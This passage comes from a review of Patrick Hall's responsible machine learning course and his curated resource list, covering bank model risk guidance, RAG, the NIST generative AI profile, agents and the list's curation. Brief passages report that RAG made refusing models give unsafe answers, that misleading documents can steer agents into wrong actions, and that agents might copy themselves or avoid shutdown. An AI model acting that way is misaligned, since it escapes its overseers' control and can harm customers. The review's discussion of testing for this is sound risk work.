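6. People who didn't build the model review it and its documentation, and someone with authority approves or rejects it.
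7. After launch, the bank monitors the model, gives customers a way to challenge decisions and repairs or withdraws the model if necessary.

In practice, the bank will have to return to earlier steps. For example, if it switches to another version of the model at step 4, the Shapley values from step 3 describe a model it no longer uses.

Documentation matters because the people who understand a model eventually leave. The bank also needs a plan for failures. In a talk from late 2023, *Risk Management for LLMs*, Hall recommends a "kill switch" but points out that turning a system off is harder than it sounds, because the manager with the authority to do it may be on a different continent from the engineer who knows how.

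SR 11-7, the banking guidance in the Lecture 6 reading, is best known for "effective challenge", the idea that knowledgeable people who are independent of a model's developers should question the model and be able to get it changed. The Federal Reserve has replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which keeps the main elements, including the validation of models from outside vendors, so the older letter is still useful for learning the practice.

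But because the new guidance isn't enforceable, a manager can now argue more easily for skipping validation, even though the bank would still bear the losses from a bad model. The regulators also withdrew several related documents, listed in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). One was the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, the kind of model most of the course covers.

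### Lecture 7: answering from documents

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Hall added the lecture on these models in June 2023, under the title "Preliminary Risk Mitigation Proposals for Language Models", according to the change record under his GitHub username (jphall663, 2023). The tools at that point were mainly public test sets for bias, toxic language and false answers. He later dropped "Preliminary" from the title and added an exercise in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers using documents fetched for the question.

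For the exercise, students download a folder, open its notebook in Colab and connect it to Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, according to the instructions from jphall663. A Stanford lecture outlines how RAG works in general. Suppose a bank employee asks which reasons the bank may give for refusing a higher credit limit:

1. Beforehand, software divides the bank's policy documents into short passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
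2. The software converts the employee's question into an embedding in the same way.
3. It compares the question with the stored passages and selects the closest ones.
4. It gives the language model the question together with these passages.
5. The language model writes an answer based on them.

A common way to compare two embeddings, q for the question and d for a passage, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

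Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. If the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6) and that of a passage on refusals is (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48, or 0.96. (All the embeddings in this example have length 1 as vectors, so the division changes nothing.) A passage on branch opening hours, at (−0.6, 0.8), has a similarity to the question of −0.48 + 0.48, or 0, so the software would pick the passage on refusals.

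RAG makes the language model less dependent on its training data, which may be out of date or lack the bank's policies. The employee can also check the answer against the passages. But the software may select the wrong passages, the documents may contain mistakes, and the language model may misinterpret the passages or add information that isn't in them.

RAG also does not make harmful answers less likely. Sebastian Gehrmann, a researcher at Bloomberg, found that many language models that had refused a dangerous question gave unsafe answers once he combined them with RAG, according to SuperDataScience's *Why RAG Makes LLMs Less Safe (And How to Fix It)*. The models he tested are older than those in use in late 2026, so the rates may have changed. This is a reason for banks to test the complete system, since a language model that is safe by itself may behave differently with documents attached.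 In TWIML's *RAG Risks*, Gehrmann also proposes a separate set of risk categories for financial services.

Hall is wary of using language models for credit. In *Risk Management for LLMs*, he cites a chatbot that discusses regulated credit matters with customers as an example of high risk and little benefit. He also advises against using generative AI to make decisions, because other kinds of model are designed for that.

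### The NIST profile and the Hall and Atherton templates

The set reading for Lecture 7 is the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), a companion to the AI RMF that NIST published in July 2024. Autio, Schwartz, Hall and five others wrote it. The profile describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. These include confabulation (false statements that sound confident), leaks of private data, help with dangerous weapons, and excessive trust by users. It suggests more than 200 actions, grouped under the AI RMF's four functions.

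The GWU outline assigns pages 1–12 and 47–53, which describe the risks and include an appendix on governance, testing before release, tracing the origin of content, and reporting incidents. It omits the long tables of actions in between, so students learn about the risks in more detail than how to address them.

NIST wrote the profile under a 2023 presidential order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The profile was always voluntary, and it was still on NIST's website in March 2026. It is unclear whether the agency has revised it since.

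Organisations that want something more practical can turn to Hall and Atherton (2024), in *Generative AI Risk Management Resources*. This is a set of free templates that Hall wrote with Daniel Atherton, based on a draft of the profile. Users rate how likely an incident is and how much harm it would do, each on a five-level scale, and a grid combines the two ratings into a risk tier. The recommended testing depends on the level of risk:

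| Risk of the system | Recommended testing |
|---|---|
| Low | Standard test sets |
| Medium | Standard test sets and red teaming |
| High | Standard test sets, red teaming, structured experiments and human feedback |

The templates also connect the newer risks to categories banks already use. Confabulation, for instance, appears under model, operational and reputational risk, so a bank can assign it to existing teams.

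Hall and Atherton say the templates lack the higher-level policy wording that would tie them together and a method for estimating business losses from test results. The second gap is serious because Hall defines risk as the likelihood of something bad multiplied by its cost. Suppose a bank's assistant answers 2% of test questions wrongly and staff ask it 10,000 questions a year. If the test questions are typical, the bank can expect about 200 wrong answers a year, but the templates don't help it estimate whether these will cost $2,000 or $2 million.

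Hall and Atherton say the templates are for non-commercial use, but they license them under Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, which allows commercial use. Given this conflict, a bank should probably ask them before using the templates.

### What carries over to AI agents

Lectures 1 to 5 are mostly about models of tabular data (records in rows and columns). Lecture 6 is more general. Lecture 7 is the only one about language models and the only one without an assignment.

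There is a good case for this balance. A 1.5-credit course can't cover everything, and lenders still need models that estimate an applicant's risk from their records and give reasons for the result. Students can also check their work more easily on these models, because it is known whether each past customer defaulted. Software examples for language models go out of date quickly, while the formulas for AIR and log loss stay the same.

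Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, makes a similar argument about bank supervision in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026). He argues that examiners already have tools for checking that AI systems operate safely. The OCC's framework for examiners, which Newsroom America reported on 4 November 2026, also treats AI as changing existing risks, such as credit and operational risk, rather than as a separate category.

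But by late 2026 many organisations also use AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps and can take actions, such as looking up an account or sending a letter. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) argues that banks have to manage the risks of agents even though regulators have held back from giving definitive guidance.

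Much of Lectures 4 and 6 applies to agents. A bank should restrict which accounts and programs an agent can reach, limit how fast it can act, record what it does and have a way to stop it. Independent review is at least as important as these controls. The OCC framework suggests basing controls on the possible consequences rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may need closer supervision than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

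Other methods need adapting. If an agent recommends approvals, the bank can still calculate an AIR from the results. It can also do a form of sensitivity analysis by changing one fact in an application and running the agent again. Since an agent may give different answers to the same application, the bank would have to run both versions many times to tell a real effect from chance.

The explanation methods in Lectures 1 and 2 carry over least to agents. A monotonic constraint needs an input that can go up or down, and a Shapley value divides a single number. An agent may read several documents, write to a customer and change a record, with no single prediction to explain. Small error rates also compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Testing the steps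 one by one could therefore make the agent look much more reliable than it is.

RAG is only partial preparation for this, because a misleading document that would cause a chatbot to give a wrong answer can cause an agent to take a wrong action before anyone has read the output. Hall's view of the more unusual risks also needs updating. In *Risk Management for LLMs*, he was talking about the chatbots of 2023 when he called it a waste of resources to manage risks such as a system copying itself or avoiding being shut down. A bank should at least test whether an agent that can run programs and use accounts stays within its permissions and stops when told to.

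One lecture on language models may have been reasonable in 2023, but it seems too little for students who will have to approve or supervise agents. Hall's other class, Practical AI, may cover some of what they need. In Responsible Machine Learning, he could keep the credit models and add a graded exercise in which students review the record of an agent's actions, find where it went wrong and decide which permissions to remove.

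## The list of responsible AI resources, and who uses the list and the course

Lecture 6 refers students to Hall's list, which covers much more than seven lectures can. In January 2026, the list included a field guide to governing AI agents and a taxonomy of the ways agents fail, according to the Ecosyste.ms index of its contents.

### How an awesome list works

An "awesome list" is a GitHub page of links on one subject, which its owner maintains with help from readers. Anyone with a GitHub account can propose an entry. GitHub's *Pull requests with Update readme.md* describes the usual steps. The contributor opens the list's file, adds a line, explains the change and submits a "pull request", which asks the owner to accept it. The owner may first ask for corrections, usually because the entry has spelling mistakes or breaks the list's rules.

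By convention, contributors to awesome lists choose links carefully and describe each one briefly. The lists are "curations of the best, not everything", according to tenten.co's *Contribution Guidelines*. Hall's list describes most of its software but little else. It also isn't very selective, with more than 40 glossaries and dictionaries of AI terms.

Anyone who makes over 100 edits to the list can become a named co-author. In March 2025, the suggested citation in *Awesome Machine Learning Interpretability* named Hall and Daniel Atherton and used "et al." for everyone else. Atherton also wrote the generative AI templates with Hall.

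### From interpretability software to AI policy

Hall created the list on 21 June 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-machine-learning-interpretability*. His July 2020 version, jpatrickhall's *awesome-machine-learning-interpretability*, was mainly a catalogue of software. In September 2023 he rebuilt the list and kept the older version in an archive file.

Policy then took up more and more of the page. In a version of GitHub's *Awesome Machine Learning Interpretability* from about spring 2024, the official documents were still in one long, roughly alphabetical list. By January 2025 they were grouped under headings for 20 countries and territories, and by March for 27.

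| Subject | July 2020 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | More than 110 packages, with interpretable models in a section of their own | One list for each programming language, with interpretable models and explanation tools mixed |
| Tutorials | 13 | 19 |
| Free books | 3 | 33, many of them decades old |
| Courses | 5 | 28 |
| Official documents | 24 | Many more, by country and international body, plus a section of laws and drafts |
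| Review papers | 20 | No separate section |
| Red teaming | No section | 37 entries |
| AI incidents | One database and a response checklist | 14 databases and other resources, plus a list of papers |
| University policies on AI | None | 42 |

The 2020 arrangement of the software matched the distinction behind Lectures 1 and 2, so a bank that wanted to replace its GBM could go straight to the interpretable models. The 2025 version lists the EBM just before ExplainaBoard, a tool for analysing the output of other systems, and readers have to already know which one is an interpretable model.

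The list's section of review papers once included Rudin's argument against explaining black-box models. The closest section in 2025, on critiques of AI, is mostly about generative AI, so newcomers are less likely to come across the dispute over such explanations.

The list also links to saved copies of official documents that governments have taken offline. In March 2025 this collection had 23 entries, 19 of them from the US federal government. They include the 2023 presidential order on AI and the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which both disappeared from the White House website in January 2025. The curators say documents can vanish for political reasons or through routine updates.

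The list has probably been reorganized again since then. In June 2026, Context Awesome, an index that AI assistants can search, showed only two entries for *awesome-machine-learning-interpretability*, "AI Governance and Policy Resources" and "AI Assessment and Implementation Resources", both under the heading "Library Main Branches". Ecosyste.ms still showed the older sections in January, so Hall seems to have divided the list in the first half of the year.

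The evidence for this is thin, because an automated index can misread a page. The "branches" could be two ordinary pages or GitHub branches, which are parallel versions of a project's files. It is unclear who curates them now. In June, *jphall663 repositories* still listed the repository in Hall's account, last changed on the 3rd, but Atherton or others may do much of the curating.

### A model validator's search

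Suppose the bank asks a validator, an employee who reviews models that other people built, to check its GBM for credit limits. In the March 2025 version of the list, she could find these entries:

| Her question | Part of the list | Useful entries |
|---|---|---|
| What must the bank tell a customer it refuses? | US federal guidance | Regulation B, and a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau article on giving reasons when a lender uses AI |
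| How should she review the model? | Archived documents, Canada, Singapore | US guidance on model risk management, a Canadian draft guideline, and a 2024 review by Singapore's central bank |
| Which inputs led to a refusal? | Python software | shap, which calculates Shapley values |
| Would an interpretable model do? | Python and R software | EBM, monotonic GBM |
| Does the model disadvantage a group? | Python software, US federal guidance | solas-ai-disparity, which tests for bias, and the official questions and answers on the 1978 hiring guidelines |

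This is a good selection, and she could compare how regulators in three countries approach the same problem. But she would have to know what to look for, because the page, unlike Hall's course, doesn't connect the legal duty to give reasons with the software that calculates Shapley values. If the two new collections match their titles, she would also have to search one for the rules and the other for the tools.

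She would also need to check the dates. If she used a copy of this version in late 2026, she would find US model risk guidance that regulators replaced in April and nothing about the July change to Regulation B.

Some of the list's descriptions could mislead readers. The entry on monotonic constraints in XGBoost, a popular program for training GBMs, credits them with "enhancing model performance". In the 2020 experiments by Hall and his colleagues, the monotonic GBM did slightly worse than the unconstrained one. Another entry describes xgboostExplainer as making XGBoost models "fully interpretable", although it only explains their predictions after training. The curators copy most software descriptions word for word from the projects' pages, so readers often get the makers' opinion of their own software.

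### The quality of the curation

Outside the software and benchmark sections, most entries are bare titles. The validator can't tell from the list whether a document is binding, how long it is or whether the curators thought it was any good, and the rough alphabetical order doesn't help her choose. There are a few exceptions, such as a paper on language models that hack software, which has a rebuttal directly below it in the copy of *Awesome Machine Learning Interpretability* at awesome.facts.dev.

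Official and unofficial guidance can also be hard to tell apart. The curators reserve one section for guidance from outside government, but it includes documents from the Library of Congress, Singapore's media regulator and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. It also includes Amazon's privacy notice and an article by AuditBoard, which sells auditing software. A reader who doesn't recognise the names could give a company's marketing the same weight as a regulator's report.

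Other mistakes suggest that nobody regularly checks every entry. One report on a public red teaming event appears twice in the same section, under slightly different titles. An entry labelled "Brown University" links to Boston University's website.

Links also stop working. By March 2025 the curators had marked a RAND report on legal liability for AI as "broken/missing". The January version linked to a Google paper on AI agents through a temporary LinkedIn address containing what looks like an expiry date of 16 January. The curators do label some old software, such as scikit-fairness, which has merged with another project.

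Hall has a commercial interest in the list. HallResearch.ai, the consultancy he founded in 2023, sponsors the list's upkeep. According to Hall's CV, the firm advises on AI risk, audits models and trains companies' staff, so a bank that finds the list useful is a potential client. Hall wrote or co-wrote at least ten of the works listed, including two of the 33 free books, the course and an essay in the section on critiques of AI. The AI Incident Database, whose board he leads, is listed first among the resources on incidents.

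These are reasons for caution, but they don't show that the choices are bad. Hall's works are a small share of the many hundreds of entries, and he discloses the sponsorship near the top of the page. The AI Incident Database was on the list in 2020, before he joined its board. The list also links to competing databases and to other awesome lists on the same subject.

In 2020, Hall introduced the list as "probably biased and incomplete" and warned readers not to treat it as legal compliance advice. By about spring 2024, the introduction no longer included either warning. Both would be more useful now, because the list contains far more law and official guidance than it did in 2020.

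The list is still a good place to find documents that a search might miss, such as Iceland's plan for AI or Kentucky's policy for a state agency. Because it is open to contributions, people can add guidance from their own country and correct mistakes. In April 2026, SourcePulse's *awesome-machine-learning-interpretability* showed five pull requests in 30 days, though the curators may have made some themselves. The list works best for someone who already knows the subject and can judge the sources. A beginner would do better to start with the course or one good book.

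### The licence

Online directories give different licences for the list. SourcePulse lists it under MIT, a software licence that requires copies to keep the copyright notice. Ecosyste.ms lists it under CC0 1.0, by which the owner gives up copyright as far as the law allows, so that anyone can reuse the work without giving credit.

The list's licence is very probably CC0, unless Hall changed it after May 2024. Ecosyste.ms lists CC0 in the repository's technical details, along with the name of the licence file. SourcePulse mentions MIT in a general summary that makes at least one other doubtful claim, that the list covers "over 50 countries and international bodies". The March 2025 contents page names 27 countries and territories and only a few international bodies. The licence applies only to the list, so the linked books and software keep their own terms.

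### Stars, forks and copies

GitHub users can star a project, to bookmark it or show approval, or fork it, which means copying it to their own account. The figures for the list come from an archived copy of Hall's profile, jphall663, for 2020, from Ecosyste.ms for 2024 and from *jphall663 repositories* for 2026:

| Date | Stars | Forks | New stars per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
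| September 2020 | About 1,800 | 343 | 67 (since June 2018) |
| May 2024 | 3,466 | 575 | 38 |
| June 2026 | 4,041 | 629 | 23 |

The list has kept growing, but it gains stars at about a third of its early rate. Interest in the subject may have levelled off, or people may now ask an AI assistant for resources instead. The total number of stars is also a poor measure of current use, because someone who starred the list in 2019 and never returned still counts.

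Hall's list has more GitHub stars than two similar lists. One, which the user lopusz started six months before Hall's, had 901 stars and 141 forks in May 2024, about a quarter of Hall's figures, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-interpretable-machine-learning*. By April 2026 it had not changed in three years and had gained no stars in 30 days, according to SourcePulse's *awesome-interpretable-machine-learning*, while Hall's gained 16. The other, a narrower list of research papers, has 264 stars, according to SourcePulse's *interpretability-literature*.

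Hall's list probably did better partly because he kept updating it and because it covers more subjects. But three lists are too few to show that it is the most popular in the field. It also competes with newer lists, such as the one in Ecosyste.ms' *AwesomeResponsibleAI*, which dates from 2021 and covers research, tools and regulation.

The course has a much smaller following on GitHub. Ecosyste.ms counted 37 stars and 24 forks for its repository in May 2025, five years after Hall created it. An older repository with materials for two GWU course numbers already had 213 stars and 162 forks in September 2020.

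The course has about two forks for every three stars, while the list has fewer than one for every six. Students may fork the course to do their assignments, which would explain the difference. If so, the course's forks reflect the size of Hall's classes more than outside interest. The star count also excludes anyone who reads the notes or runs a notebook without starring the repository.

A fork doesn't show that anyone uses the copy. One copy, in agarbuno's account, has no stars, according to Ecosyste.ms. In another, hedema's *awesome machine learning interpretability*, the introduction is almost the same as in 2020, but hedema's username replaces Hall's as the contact. CC0 allows this, though readers of that copy may not realise that Hall compiled the list.

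### Other lists, citations and teaching

Ecosyste.ms shows 15 other lists that link to Hall's. One of them, awesome_quantmetry, shares its name with a French AI consultancy, so people at that firm may have used Hall's list. But people who compile lists sometimes gather links in bulk without looking at them closely. Another of the 15 lists puts Hall's under Monkey C, a programming language for Garmin sports watches. Some of the 15, including Awesome-explainable-AI, also appear on Hall's list.

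A citation in a research paper would be better evidence, because the researcher has chosen to credit the list. Hall makes the list easy to cite by providing the reference in five formats. But a paper might cite it only as further reading, which wouldn't show that the list influenced the research. For the course, the best evidence would be another teacher's syllabus that reused the lectures or notebooks, since it would show that someone else found them good enough to teach from.

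The directories that count stars don't track citations in papers or reuse in syllabi. They also don't record use inside companies or regulators, where a validator can consult the list without leaving a public trace. The amount of this internal use is therefore uncertain, and the small number of stars for the course doesn't rule it out.

Other institutions have invited Hall to speak on the subjects he teaches. His CV lists guest lectures on model debugging at Duke University and responsible AI at Georgetown University in 2021, and on explainable models at North Carolina State University in 2023. He also chaired a session on AI in consumer finance at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia in 2024. These invitations show demand for his expertise, but the hosts may never have used his list or course materials.

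Hall won the Outstanding Faculty Award of the university's master's programme in business analytics in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2026, according to the GW School of Business. The 2019 award came before he created the course repository, and he has taught several other classes in the programme, so the later awards may not be specifically for Responsible Machine Learning.

The school also lists a 2025 gold medal from the Department of Commerce, probably for his work with NIST, which is part of that department. His place on an "AI 100" list in 2024 is harder to judge because the school attributes the list to *American Banker*, a trade publication, while Hall's CV attributes it to H2O.ai, his former employer.
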